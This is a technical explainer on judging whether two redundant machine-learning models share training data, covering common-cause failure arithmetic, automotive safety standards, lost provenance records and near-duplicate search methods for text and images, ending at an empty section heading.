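# Reconstructing Missing Training-Data Records to Judge Whether Two Machine-Learning Models Are Independent

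## Why shared training data matters when one model backs up another

Redundancy means giving one safety task to two or more components, called channels, so that if one fails, another can still do the task. Aircraft carry duplicate flight computers, and chemical plants carry duplicate pressure switches. Some newer systems duplicate machine-learning models. For example, two trained networks might each look for pedestrians, with the car braking if either finds one. *Homogeneous Redundancy*, a design pattern for AI systems from the Australian research agency CSIRO, uses two brake-control components as its example. Redundancy is useful only if the channels tend to fail on different occasions. Two models trained on the same photographs share any gaps in them, so they may well miss the same pedestrian.

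An assessor judging whether two models are independent would ideally start from a provenance record, which shows where the training data came from, what people did to it and which model they trained on it. Often nobody kept one. The assessor can then try to infer the history from surviving files, metadata or the trained models themselves, and the result is called reconstructed provenance. Its usefulness depends first on how shared data can affect a model and its backup.

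### The arithmetic of two channels

Engineers usually state a channel's failure probability per demand, meaning per occasion on which the channel has to act. Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands. If one channel's failure on an input does not change the probability that the other fails on it, the pair has failure independence, and the probability that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

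Multiplying the failure rates of two channels is attractive because it reduces the testing a team must do. To show with 95% confidence that a channel fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, a team needs about 3,000 representative demands without a failure. To show one in a million directly, it needs about three million. A team that can multiply could test each channel to the one-in-1,000 level and claim one in a million for the pair. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) concluded that redundancy does not necessarily solve the testing problem, because the errors of the networks in its experiments were correlated.

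The usual correction is the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear plant in the 1970s. It splits each channel's failures into two groups. A fraction β (beta) come from causes that defeat both channels at once, and the rest strike each channel separately. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes both channels fail. The second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. With p at one in 1,000, the results are as follows.

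| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both channels fail | If the first fails, the second fails too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% of the time |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1% of the time |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 10% of the time |

So a common cause behind one failure in a hundred makes the pair roughly ten times worse than the product suggests, and one behind a tenth of failures makes it a hundred times worse. The first term dominates even when β is small, and the usual remedies work poorly against it. With β fixed at 10%, making each channel ten times more reliable improves the pair only tenfold, whereas a pair of independent channels would improve a hundredfold. Adding a third channel doesn't help if the shared cause affects it too.

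A relay wears out at an unpredictable moment, but a trained network generally gives the same answer to the same input every time, so its failure probability is the fraction of the inputs it receives that it gets wrong. A common cause is then a region of inputs that both networks get wrong for the same reason. Comparing their outputs will not reveal that region if both give the same wrong answer. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019) raised this problem for DeepXplore, a tool that searches for inputs on which several networks disagree and so cannot detect a sensor fault that makes them all misclassify in the same way. That literature review found no method, in the papers it covered, for identifying common-cause failure modes in this kind of control software.

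Nobody can determine β just by inspecting two models. For hardware, the general functional-safety standard IEC 61508 includes a scoring method that turns features such as physical separation into a value for β, but the method has no entry for a shared dataset. Engineers still have to assume some value when they divide a safety target among subsystems that back each other up, because the division depends on how often those subsystems fail together. 王 (2026), in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, reported on a new Chinese-led project for an international standard on automotive AI safety. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, gave a ceiling of one failure per 10,000 operating hours for automated driving, which engineers must then divide among AI subsystems.

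### How training data becomes a common cause

Overlap is training material that two channels share. It can exist at several levels, and a search for identical files detects only the shallowest.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driving dataset that lacks night scenes although the vehicle is meant to operate at night. If the main model and its backup are both trained on that dataset, both will be weak after dark, even if their network designs differ.

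Shared labelling guidelines can cause the same problem even when the two models have no training images in common. Suppose two teams film their own streets but use the same published guideline, under which annotators skip any pedestrian who is more than four-fifths hidden. Both models then learn to treat a head above a parked car as background. A quality check against the guideline would not catch this, because both sets of labels follow it correctly.

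Two manufacturers might also write their own guidelines but send their footage to the same labelling vendor, which runs an automatic labelling model and then pays people to correct the output. Abbaspour and colleagues note that such models make errors and that human review is slow because the errors are unpredictable. If the vendor's model misses flatbed trailers and its reviewers don't catch the omission, both manufacturers receive labels with the trailers missing. Each may have a complete record of its own images without knowing that the other uses the same vendor.

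A pretrained model is a network that has already been trained on a large body of data and that others can adapt to their own tasks. Two teams that start from the same pretrained model inherit whatever it learned badly, even if everything they add is separate. Models can also inherit errors from "teacher" models, whose outputs are used to train other models. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Alpamayo, an open-source teacher suite that Nvidia released for developing driving systems. If a teacher mistook low sun behind a traffic light for a green signal, it could pass that error to channels at two companies that had never exchanged files.

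Overlap does harm only where the shared data is wrong or sparse. Two channels can share a million ordinary daylight photographs without those photographs causing any of their failures. Splitting data between channels also leaves each model with less to learn from. On the figures above, splitting can still be worthwhile. If separation cut β from 10% to 1% but doubled each channel's own failure rate, the pair would fail together about once in 42,000 demands, compared with once in 10,000 before. Whether separation would reduce β by anything like that much has to be tested, and can't be inferred from the amount of overlap.

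### Two meanings of independence

Two models may be called "independent" because they were developed separately, with different teams, data, labels and starting points, or because one model's failure doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The second sense justifies multiplying their failure probabilities to get the probability that both fail. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses "independence" in two similar senses. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines it as either the absence of dependent failure between elements that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement, or organisational separation of the parties involved. The standard's 2011 edition defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the simple product of their separate probabilities.

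Much of the engineering literature treats separate development as a way to keep models from failing together. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes redundant learned components with different model types, learning data and development teams. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) finds that learned components can differ in two ways, the kind of model and the training dataset. But *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) identifies the correlation between the components' failures as the factor that determines how much design diversity is worth. That correlation depends on how the models behave, and two teams working separately can still produce models that both fail in fog.

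Provenance records, whether original or reconstructed, are direct evidence only of whether two models were developed separately. A perfect record could establish that the models have no image, label or ancestor in common, which would rule out one set of reasons for them to fail together. They could still fail together for other reasons, such as inputs that are hard for any camera. Similarly, a record of heavy overlap is a reason to suspect that the models' errors coincide, but it doesn't establish that they do.

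Where they can, assessors should measure coincident failure directly by running both channels on the same inputs and counting the times both are wrong. This doesn't require the training records, but it takes a large sample. Ruling out a joint failure rate above one in 10,000, with 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 demands with no coincident failure, and ruling out one in 100,000 takes about 300,000. The test inputs must also resemble real use, including the rare scenes that both training sets may have lacked. For failure rates too low to test, assessors need other reasons to believe the models are independent, and the history of the training data is one of the few they can investigate.

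### Dependent failures and data in the functional-safety documents

Part 9 of the automotive standard ISO 26262 specifies requirements for analysing dependent failures, according to the scope reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). Clause 7 covers this analysis, and an informative annex offers a framework for identifying such failures. The consultancy exida, in *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, describes the analysis as a way to determine whether a single event or cause can violate a safety goal by affecting elements that should be independent.

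The same scope statement excludes the nominal performance of the systems it covers. A network that runs exactly as built but misses a pedestrian has not malfunctioned in the way a broken circuit has, so it is debatable whether two such misses count as dependent failures under Part 9. Engineers can still apply the method to trained models. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) adapts the standard's dependent-failures report for software to machine learning, using the example of two models that take images from one camera, where a corrupted sensor might make both fail. The same kind of analysis would fit a shared dataset. Part 9 is also under revision, and Genorma's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* lists the new project as registered on 21 October 2024.

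ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, which covers AI in safety functions across industries, comes closer to the question. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical adoption of it. The report recommends combining redundancy with diversity to make systematic failures less likely, including through different teams, separate labelling rules and different training data. It gives no threshold for how different the data must be. One passage describes training several models independently so that they will seldom go wrong on the same inputs. Where a safety argument relies on redundancy, however, the report also calls for verification and validation, and for a demonstration through simulation that the redundant networks have no common-cause failures. Showing this from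 the networks' behaviour would require the sample sizes already given, and a simulator built without flatbed trailers will not reveal that both networks overlook them.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, extends to AI both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers systems that perform inadequately without malfunctioning. According to its introduction, the document adapts the redundancy patterns of TR 5469 to vehicles. Clause 11 covers data and includes a dataset lifecycle that runs from requirements to maintenance. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) interprets the document as part of a general shift in safety attention from implementation to data and tooling.

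The document lists independence as a dataset property, but in a third sense that could be confused with the other two. Abbaspour and colleagues explain that this property concerns leakage of information among datasets, and their example of a violation is splitting consecutive video frames between a training set and a test set. The property helps keep test scores reliable, but a training set and a test set could satisfy it even if both channels learned from that same training set. The document also lists traceability, which bears more directly on whether an assessor will later find a record.

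A further series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements where TR 5469 gives guidance. The British standards body BSI describes it as the work of a joint group of AI and functional-safety experts. According to the abstract that the German body DIN publishes under *Artificial intelligence*, Part 1 sets requirements for AI in safety-related functions, including requirements on processes, methods, techniques and architectures. Part 3 contains examples of application. The Serbian institute ISS's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The series therefore appears to still be in draft as of December 2026, and its wording on redundancy or data could change before publication.

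### How the records go missing

Purchased models are a common source of gaps in training-data records. A supplier delivers the weights, an interface and a performance sheet, but treats the training data as a trade secret. The supplier may also have adapted the model from one made by another developer, who describes the data only as "public sources". Someone who buys two such models from different suppliers can't tell from the invoices whether both were adapted from the same original model.

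A company can lose its training-data records when staff leave. For example, the engineer who assembled a training set remembers leaving out the rainy footage from March because the camera housing leaked. The script that selected the data was in a personal folder, and someone deleted the intermediate files to save on storage. After the engineer leaves, the company still has the model and a directory of images, but no record of which images it used to train the model.

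Data scraped from the web is often poorly documented from the start. Large image collections may circulate as lists of links, and links stop working or come to point to different pictures. The same photograph can also appear at many addresses, so two lists with no links in common may still lead to many of the same images.

Merging datasets destroys information about where items came from, even when every original source was well documented. A team that combines five datasets will typically rename the files, resize the images, convert the labels to one scheme and discard duplicates. Unless the team carries an identifier through each step, nobody can later tell which source an item came from. Anonymisation, which Abbaspour and colleagues include among the routine operations on driving data, can also remove the identifying details that would have linked two copies of a recording.

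Retraining can also create overlap between two channels that began with separate data. In the "data flywheel" that Abbaspour and colleagues describe, developers continuously collect a deployed model's mistakes, relabel them, retrain the model and release it again. Any of these cycles can introduce shared data, for instance when both channels receive the same batch of corrected night scenes. A provenance record that was accurate for the first release may therefore no longer describe the model in the car.

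## Deciding what to look for and what evidence survives

The example used from here on is invented. A carmaker fits a vehicle with two pedestrian detectors, A and B, and either one can trigger emergency braking. The carmaker trained A itself, and all 400,000 of A's training images survive. It bought B from a supplier and has B's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Only 250,000 of B's estimated 1,000,000 training images survive, and nobody kept a log of the training run. An assessor has to judge whether A and B learned from the same material.

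### Levels of overlap

The assessor should first decide which kinds of overlap could make both detectors miss the same pedestrian. The simplest kind is identical files, though different dataset names can hide them. For *CityPersons*, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) drew new pedestrian boxes on 5,000 street images from an existing dataset, Cityscapes. Two suppliers could therefore truthfully name different datasets and still have trained on the same photographs, with the same gaps. Near-duplicates, such as cropped or recompressed copies, can cause the same joint failures.

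Two datasets can also cover the same places without sharing any files. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured this kind of overlap between the training and evaluation data within two driving datasets. In nuScenes, more than 80% of the validation and test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample, and in Argoverse 2 more than 40% did. The models tested draw maps of lanes and crossings from camera images. When the training and evaluation data shared no locations, some of them lost more than 45 points on a 100-point accuracy scale, because they had partly memorised the streets. Two channels trained on separate drives through the same districts could likewise both do well there and fail elsewhere. The drop would probably be smaller for pedestrian detectors, because pedestrians don't stay in fixed locations as kerbs do.

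Images from a shared source may also come from the same cameras. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that image networks retain traces of the camera and of processing such as compression, and that these traces can distort what the networks recognise. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) found correlations between such traces and image content in standard training collections. If one camera took most of the pedestrian pictures in a shared source, both detectors might rely on its traces and do worse with a different camera.

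Models trained on the same labels learn the same individual mistakes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a popular driving dataset, and found at least 18% missing or inaccurate. Their corrected labels include many small figures that the original labels omit, so two detectors trained on the originals could both learn to treat distant people as background.

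Two models could share labelling rules such as Waymo's, which *CorrMem* (2026) reproduces. These rules tell annotators to leave an object unlabelled if they can't tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian, so models trained under them get no labelled examples of the most doubtful figures. The rules also class a person riding a bicycle as a cyclist, so two detectors trained only on the pedestrian class might both fail to detect cyclists.

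Synthetic-data generators raise a similar problem, because two teams could generate entirely different images with the same simulator and both sets would lack whatever the simulator leaves out. Abbaspour and colleagues mention CARLA, a driving simulator that can produce scenes too dangerous to stage on a road. If the library of figures in such a simulator included nobody in a wheelchair, neither team's model would learn about wheelchairs from its images.

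The evidence on shared pretrained models is mixed. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022) found that a pretrained model's biases tend to persist after further training, even when the new data doesn't contain them. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found inherited biases, but could correct them with fairly small changes to the new data, often with little loss in performance. However, a team that adapts a public model may not know which bias to correct. A shared pretrained model is therefore a good reason to test for shared errors, though it doesn't prove that any remain.

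Buying B from an outside supplier answers few of these questions. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) lists what generative models in a software pipeline can share and points out that models from different vendors typically still have training data in common. The assessor of A and B would do well to start with the labelling rules and the pretrained model, since either could affect everything a detector learned.

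### Taking stock of access

The available methods depend on what the assessor can obtain. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access, where an auditor can only submit inputs and study outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights. It also describes "outside-the-box" access to information about how developers built and deployed the system. For reconstruction, the surviving datasets matter as much as access to the models.

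| What the assessor has | Methods that remain possible | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Both datasets | Search for identical files, near-duplicates and semantic duplicates (the same content in another form); compare locations, labels and metadata | Whether these files are the ones that trained the models |
| One dataset and the other model | Test the model for traces of single records (membership inference) or of the whole dataset (dataset inference); with the first model too, trace shared errors back to its training examples | Any shared material that is missing from the surviving dataset |
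| Both models only | Compare weights for signs of a common pretrained model; estimate the broad mix of training data; test both models for traces of public datasets | Which particular images either model learned from |
| Query access only | Count coincident failures; run weaker membership tests on candidate datasets; look in the outputs for signs of a common teacher model | Anything that only the weights would reveal |

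The example falls between the first two rows. The assessor can compare A's images directly with B's surviving 250,000. For the other 750,000, the assessor can only test B itself for traces of A's images.

Methods that work from models alone give coarser answers. *WARP* (2026) uses a language model's weights to estimate what share of its training data came from each subject area. Its best version had an average error of about 5 percentage points on BERT and 10 on GPT-2-Small, two older language models. Such an estimate might show that two models were both trained mostly on news, but not that they were trained on the same articles.

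*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for selecting actual documents. It compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), then picks public documents that would move the weights in the same direction. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. But the method can find useful substitutes even when the public collection contains none of the true training data, so it is poor for proving what a model was trained on, though good for imitating the model. It also needs the weights from before fine-tuning, which B's buyer may not have.

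Outputs alone can sometimes identify a teacher model. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, compared the grammatical patterns in language models' answers. They picked the right teacher for all twelve released models they tested, most of which had been trained further without any new material from that teacher. When the method doesn't identify a teacher, it doesn't rule out any of the candidates. The method also wouldn't work on a pedestrian detector, which outputs boxes and scores rather than text.

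An assessor may have to negotiate with the supplier for more access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained automated auditors with different levels of access, numbers of queries and amounts of computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring unfairness between groups, but deeper access was decisive in catching a developer who reported a model's response to the wrong input. These results do not show how much access a search for shared training data needs, but the assessor could apply the same approach by trying each planned test on models with known training data before asking the supplier for more access.

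### Secondary traces

Files and paperwork around the models can narrow the search. File names are worth checking first because it takes almost no effort. Cityscapes file names include the city and frame number, so a surviving name can identify which drive the image came from. The name shows that someone had the file, but not that anyone trained a model on it.

Timestamps can rule out possible training data. A model finished in March did not learn from photographs taken that June. The capture date stored in a photograph is more reliable than the file's date, which copying can reset.

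Storage logs are the closest substitute for a provenance record. If they show that the training server read a folder during the run, the model was probably trained on the files in that folder, although the server may have read them only for testing. The supplier may hold other records of this kind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes training-run records and checkpoint histories (lists of a model's saved versions) among the information companies can give auditors.

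Cameras often write Exif tags into photographs, recording the camera model, its settings and sometimes the time and location. Matching times and locations suggest that two photographs show the same scene, but a matching camera model alone is weak evidence because thousands of people may own that camera. Ramos and colleagues note that most datasets omit these tags. Using a collection of photographs that still had them, they tested how well the camera's manufacturer could be predicted from the picture alone. They hid 95% of each photograph and made the prediction from its embedding, a list of numbers that an image network assigns so that similar images get similar lists. With networks trained on captioned images, the predictions were right more than 20% of the time, and with some of these networks more than 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. This accuracy is far too low to link a photograph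 to a particular camera.

A licence agreement can show that a team obtained a dataset, but a missing licence shows almost nothing. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for over 70% of them. On one of those sites, Hugging Face, 66% of the licences analysed were in a different use category from the one the dataset's author had chosen.

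Invoices can establish that both models' labels came from the same vendor, and an invoice priced per image may be the best evidence of a lost dataset's size. But invoices don't show which rules the annotators followed. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 20 experts from companies and research institutes for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). One described requirements that were incomplete or altered by the time they reached annotators. Another said that teams labelling their own data may pass on details in meetings, where people soon forget them. An assessor who finds a common vendor should therefore ask for the instructions its annotators actually used and the name of the automatic labelling tool they started from.

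Quirks in the labels can point to a labelling method. For CityPersons, annotators drew a line from the top of the head to a point between the feet, and software added a box whose width was always 0.41 times its height, whether the person was standing still or striding. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) instead fits each box to the outermost parts of the body, so the proportions vary. If B's surviving labels all have the 0.41 ratio, they probably came from the CityPersons method. That method came from earlier work on another dataset, so the labels needn't have come from CityPersons itself. B's own output boxes might show the same ratio, which an assessor could check without any of its training data.

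Model documentation may name the pretrained model or the datasets. A list of the object types a model recognises can also hint at its origins. One expert interviewed by Saeeda and colleagues had used a list that turned out to come from the United States and had no category for trams. Two European detectors with that same omission may well have inherited it from one source. Documentation is only the supplier's account, so an assessor should check it against the other traces.

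Software can do only part of this work. *OriginBlame* (2026), a tool that tracks the origin of individual training records, cannot add that information to an existing dataset. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) describes DATALORE, which uses a language model to infer the missing steps between an earlier data table and a later one. The steps it proposes may be plausible, but a different series could have produced the same table.

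### Measuring overlap

Two common measures of overlap can give very different impressions of the same pair of datasets. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defined both for comparing texts. Jaccard similarity, which Broder called resemblance, is the number of items two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets together. Containment is the number of shared items divided by the size of one chosen set. For sets X and Y,

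Jaccard similarity = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

containment of X in Y = |X ∩ Y| / |X|

Suppose a dataset of 10,000 images is contained in one of 1,000,000. The containment of the small set in the large one is 1, the highest possible value, but the Jaccard similarity is 10,000/1,000,000, or 0.01. An assessor who looked only at the Jaccard similarity might report that the datasets have almost nothing in common.

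Jaccard similarity can rank the wrong dataset first. In an example from *LSH Ensemble* (2016), a paper on searching large data collections, a set with half the items of interest had a Jaccard similarity of 0.25, while a much larger set with all of them had only 0.083.

For A and B, the assessor should report containment in both directions. If B's full training set had included all 400,000 of A's images, the containment of A's set in B's would be 1, the containment of B's set in A's would be 0.4, and the Jaccard similarity would also be 0.4. The containment of 1 would mean that A learned from no image that B lacked.

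Investigators should also calculate containment separately for the scenes that matter most. Suppose A's training set had only 2,000 images of pedestrians at night, and 1,900 of them were also in B's training set. Those 1,900 are less than 0.5% of A's images but 95% of its images of pedestrians at night.

The result also depends on what the assessor counts as one item. Broder compared "a rose is a rose is a rose" with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". Their resemblance is 70% when the items are single words, 50% for pairs of words and 30% for groups of three. Two driving datasets could contain alternate frames from the same videos. They would share every drive but no frames, so the assessor should count both drives and frames.

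*Sampling-Based Estimation of Jaccard Containment and Similarity* (2025) shows how to estimate these measures from random samples when the sizes of the full sets are known. B's surviving images are a random sample only if the losses were random. If the supplier kept one disk out of four and that disk held footage from a single city, its contents are weak evidence of what the other three held.

### Setting the rules before searching

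Comparing A's 400,000 images with B's surviving 250,000 involves 100 billion pairs. A matching rule that wrongly accepted one unrelated pair in a million would produce 100,000 false matches. The assessor therefore has to set a threshold for how similar two images must be to count as a match. Anyone who sets it after seeing the results can make the overlap look large or small. It is better to tune the threshold on other material, such as altered copies of known images mixed with unrelated ones, and then keep it fixed. Jang and colleagues similarly set their threshold without using the case under test.

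Running many tests creates a similar problem. If an assessor runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Someone hoping to find nothing could instead stop after the first weak test. A plan written in advance guards against both by listing the searches, the thresholds, the amount of overlap that would count as important and the point at which to stop. The assessor should then report every search and explain why any were added later.

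The assessor should also state in the plan what they will conclude if they find no evidence of overlap. No search will find any between A and B, and by then the assessor will be tempted to treat that as proof of independence.

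## Searching two datasets for copies and near-copies

An assessor who can read both datasets can search them without access to the models. For the two pedestrian detectors, the assessor compares A's 400,000 training images with the 250,000 that survive from B's. The fastest methods find only identical files, while slower ones can also find cropped, recompressed or partly rewritten copies.

### Identical files

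A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string. Identical files always give the same string, and different files practically never do. The assessor can compute one string for each of the 650,000 images and look for strings that occur in both datasets, instead of comparing 100 billion pairs. This takes very little time. For *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) merged 1.37 million Somali documents and removed the exact duplicates in 83 seconds on a laptop. In the largest source, 17% of the documents were duplicates, even though its publishers had already cleaned it.

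Exact hashing misses a copy if even one byte has changed, as happens when someone saves a photograph at a different JPEG quality or deletes its Exif tags. The assessor can find some of these copies by removing irrelevant differences before hashing. Dahir converted all text to lower case and reduced every run of spaces to one. For images, the assessor can hash the decoded pixels instead of the file, so that edited tags no longer matter. Decoding both datasets on the same computer is safest. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, found that two common types of processor converted colours slightly differently, which is enough to change the hash.

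### Near-duplicate text

The two detectors learned from images, but the same question arises for text, for instance when two language models screen maintenance reports for signs of danger. If a report is in both training sets but a few words differ, exact hashing will miss the match. *FOLD* (Bore, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual four-step search for such near-duplicates.

Shingling splits each document into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, usually three to five words long. The three-word shingles of "the left brake hose is worn" are "the left brake", "left brake hose", "brake hose is" and "hose is worn". Changing one word of a long document alters at most three of its three-word shingles and leaves the rest intact.

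MinHash then compresses each document's shingles into a short list of numbers, called a signature. A hash function assigns a number to every shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest. It repeats this with many different hash functions (Bore and colleagues use 112), and the numbers it keeps form the signature. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2025) explain why this works in *Near-Duplicate Text Alignment under Weighted Jaccard Similarity*. Suppose two documents contain ten different shingles in total and share eight of them, so their Jaccard similarity is 8/10. A random hash function is equally likely to give the smallest number to any of the ten. The documents get the same smallest number only if it belongs to one of the eight they share, which happens with probability 8/10. The fraction of positions where two signatures match therefore estimates the documents' similarity.

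Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long for a large collection. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids this by cutting each signature into b bands of r numbers, known as rows. Two documents become a candidate pair only if they agree on every number in at least one band. If their similarity is s, they agree on a given number with probability s and on a whole band with probability s^r. They fail to agree on any of the b bands with probability (1 − s^r)^b, so

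P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

The last step, verification, compares the two documents in each candidate pair and keeps the pairs whose similarity is above a chosen threshold. It cannot recover a pair that banding did not select. The table gives the probability that banding selects a pair for two ways of dividing a signature of 64 numbers into bands.

| Similarity of the pair | 8 bands of 8 rows | 16 bands of 4 rows |
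|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.0005 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.9998 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | over 0.9999 |

Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, used 8 bands of 8 rows to remove near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.8 from a collection of old Polish texts. The search would have skipped about 23% of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8. Dahir used 16 bands of 4 rows, which misses almost none of those pairs but also selects most pairs with a similarity of 0.5, and checking them takes time. An assessor looking for overlap should usually accept the extra work. (Dahir's paper prints 0.984 and 0.632 for similarities of 0.8 and 0.5, but the formula gives the values in the table.)

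Verification can also miss pairs if it uses only signatures. With k hash functions, the estimated similarity has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/k), where s is the true similarity. For 64 functions and a true similarity of 0.8, that is 0.05, so a pair just above the threshold could easily appear below it. Dahir avoided this by calculating the exact similarity of every candidate pair.

Bore and colleagues measured how much such a search misses in practice. They compared every signature with every other for 3 million web documents, which took five days. In two hours, IBM's Data Prep Kit, which follows the four steps, found 92% of the near-duplicates with a similarity of at least 0.7. The other tools they tried on the same documents found between 51% and 82%. The five-day comparison also used MinHash, so its results omit any copy rewritten too heavily for shingles to match.

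Recall figures are easy to misread when they are measured against different baselines. Bore and colleagues' own system, FOLD, has a recall of 0.94 to 0.97 on larger collections, but this is the share it finds of what the IBM tool finds. If the IBM tool still finds 92% of what a full comparison would find in those collections, and FOLD finds nothing that the IBM tool misses, FOLD's recall against a full comparison is only about 0.86 to 0.89.

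Jaccard similarity is low when one document is much longer than the other, so this search can miss a short safety bulletin reprinted in a long manual. Kocur's search for whole-document duplicates removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. In a separate containment test afterwards, about 6% of 2,944 documents sampled for evaluation had at least half their text in the training documents. Kocur also notes that the main search cannot match a modern transcription with a scan of the same work in its old spelling, because they share too few word sequences.

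To find long passages copied word for word, the assessor can use a suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. Identical passages therefore end up next to each other. To compare two datasets, the assessor joins them with a marker at the boundary, builds the array and looks for neighbouring entries from different datasets that share, say, their first 50 words. A single changed word splits a shared passage in two, and both parts may then be too short to count.

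The method of Zhang, Qiao and colleagues tolerates such changes. It finds every passage in a collection whose estimated similarity to a query exceeds a threshold. A 1,000-word text contains about 500,000 possible passages, but neighbouring passages tend to have the same smallest hash number, so the method can store them in groups. It can also give rare words more weight. Without weights, "I read about Einstein in a book" would count as equally similar to "I roamed about in a castle" and "I studied Einstein through a book".

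### Edited images

A perceptual hash is a short code that changes little when an image changes little. *Data Leakage Detection and De-duplication in Large Scale Geospatial Image Datasets* (Adimoolam, Poullis and Averkiou, 2023) uses a common version called pHash. pHash shrinks the image and describes it as a sum of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine detail. Its 64-bit code records whether each of the 64 broadest patterns is stronger or weaker than their average. The distance between two images is the number of bits that differ between their codes. An ordinary computer can compare 100 billion code pairs in minutes, so the assessor of A and B can check every pair and avoid the losses that banding causes.

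A learned copy-detection descriptor is an embedding from a network trained to place edited copies of an image close together and other images further away. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Roy and colleagues, 2022) introduced SSCD, a widely used descriptor trained on altered images, including some that combined several pictures. SSCD scored 48 percentage points higher on a copy-detection benchmark than SimCLR, a more general method for training image networks. Copy-detection methods differ in which edits they can handle.

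| Edit | Exact hash of the file | Perceptual hash | Learned copy-detection descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exif tags removed | Fails | Survives | Survives |
| Recompressed or resized | Fails | Usually survives | Usually survives |
| Flipped | Fails | Fails unless the search also hashes flipped versions | Usually survives |
| Cropped | Fails | Often fails | Usually survives mild crops and often fails on severe ones |
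| Pasted into another picture | Fails | Fails | Often fails |

In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of search to build a collection of 104 million images. They found that flipped, cropped or colour-shifted copies could be as far apart in pHash distance as unrelated images, so no pHash threshold would separate the two. SSCD removed another 5.2 million images after the pHash search. When Aubin and colleagues inspected pairs by eye, those above their SSCD threshold were consistently near-duplicates, while those below it were related but visibly different.

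Even an invisible edit can defeat a perceptual hash. Kazempourradi and colleagues added invisible watermarks to images, and 62% of the images no longer matched their originals at the threshold used by ISCC, an international standard for such hashes. If B's supplier had watermarked its images, a search based on ISCC could miss most of the copies.

Learned descriptors also miss some copies. Papakipos, Tolias and colleagues (2022), in *Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge*, analysed a competition with 200 participants. The hardest copies to detect were severely cropped or hidden inside unrelated pictures, with small changes to individual pixels as well. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested 21 image methods on 35 edits, which ranged from mild compression to pasting the image onto another photograph. They set each threshold so that one unrelated pair in 10 million would match.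 At that setting, the best copy detector recognised 75.5% of the edited images, and the general-purpose network DINOv2 65%. An assessor could expect to recognise a larger share if the supplier had only resized and recompressed the images.

Even if only one in 10 million pairs were a false match, comparing A and B would produce about 10,000 false matches. Most false matches in the benchmark came from near-identical product photographs, and driving footage contains similarly near-identical images of long stretches of empty road. A second check on each candidate might remove some false matches. The winning entries in the 2021 competition compared candidate pairs image by image, but Kazempourradi and colleagues found no improvement from checking whether local details lined up geometrically. The assessor will therefore probably have to examine many candidates by eye.

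### Searches of real image datasets

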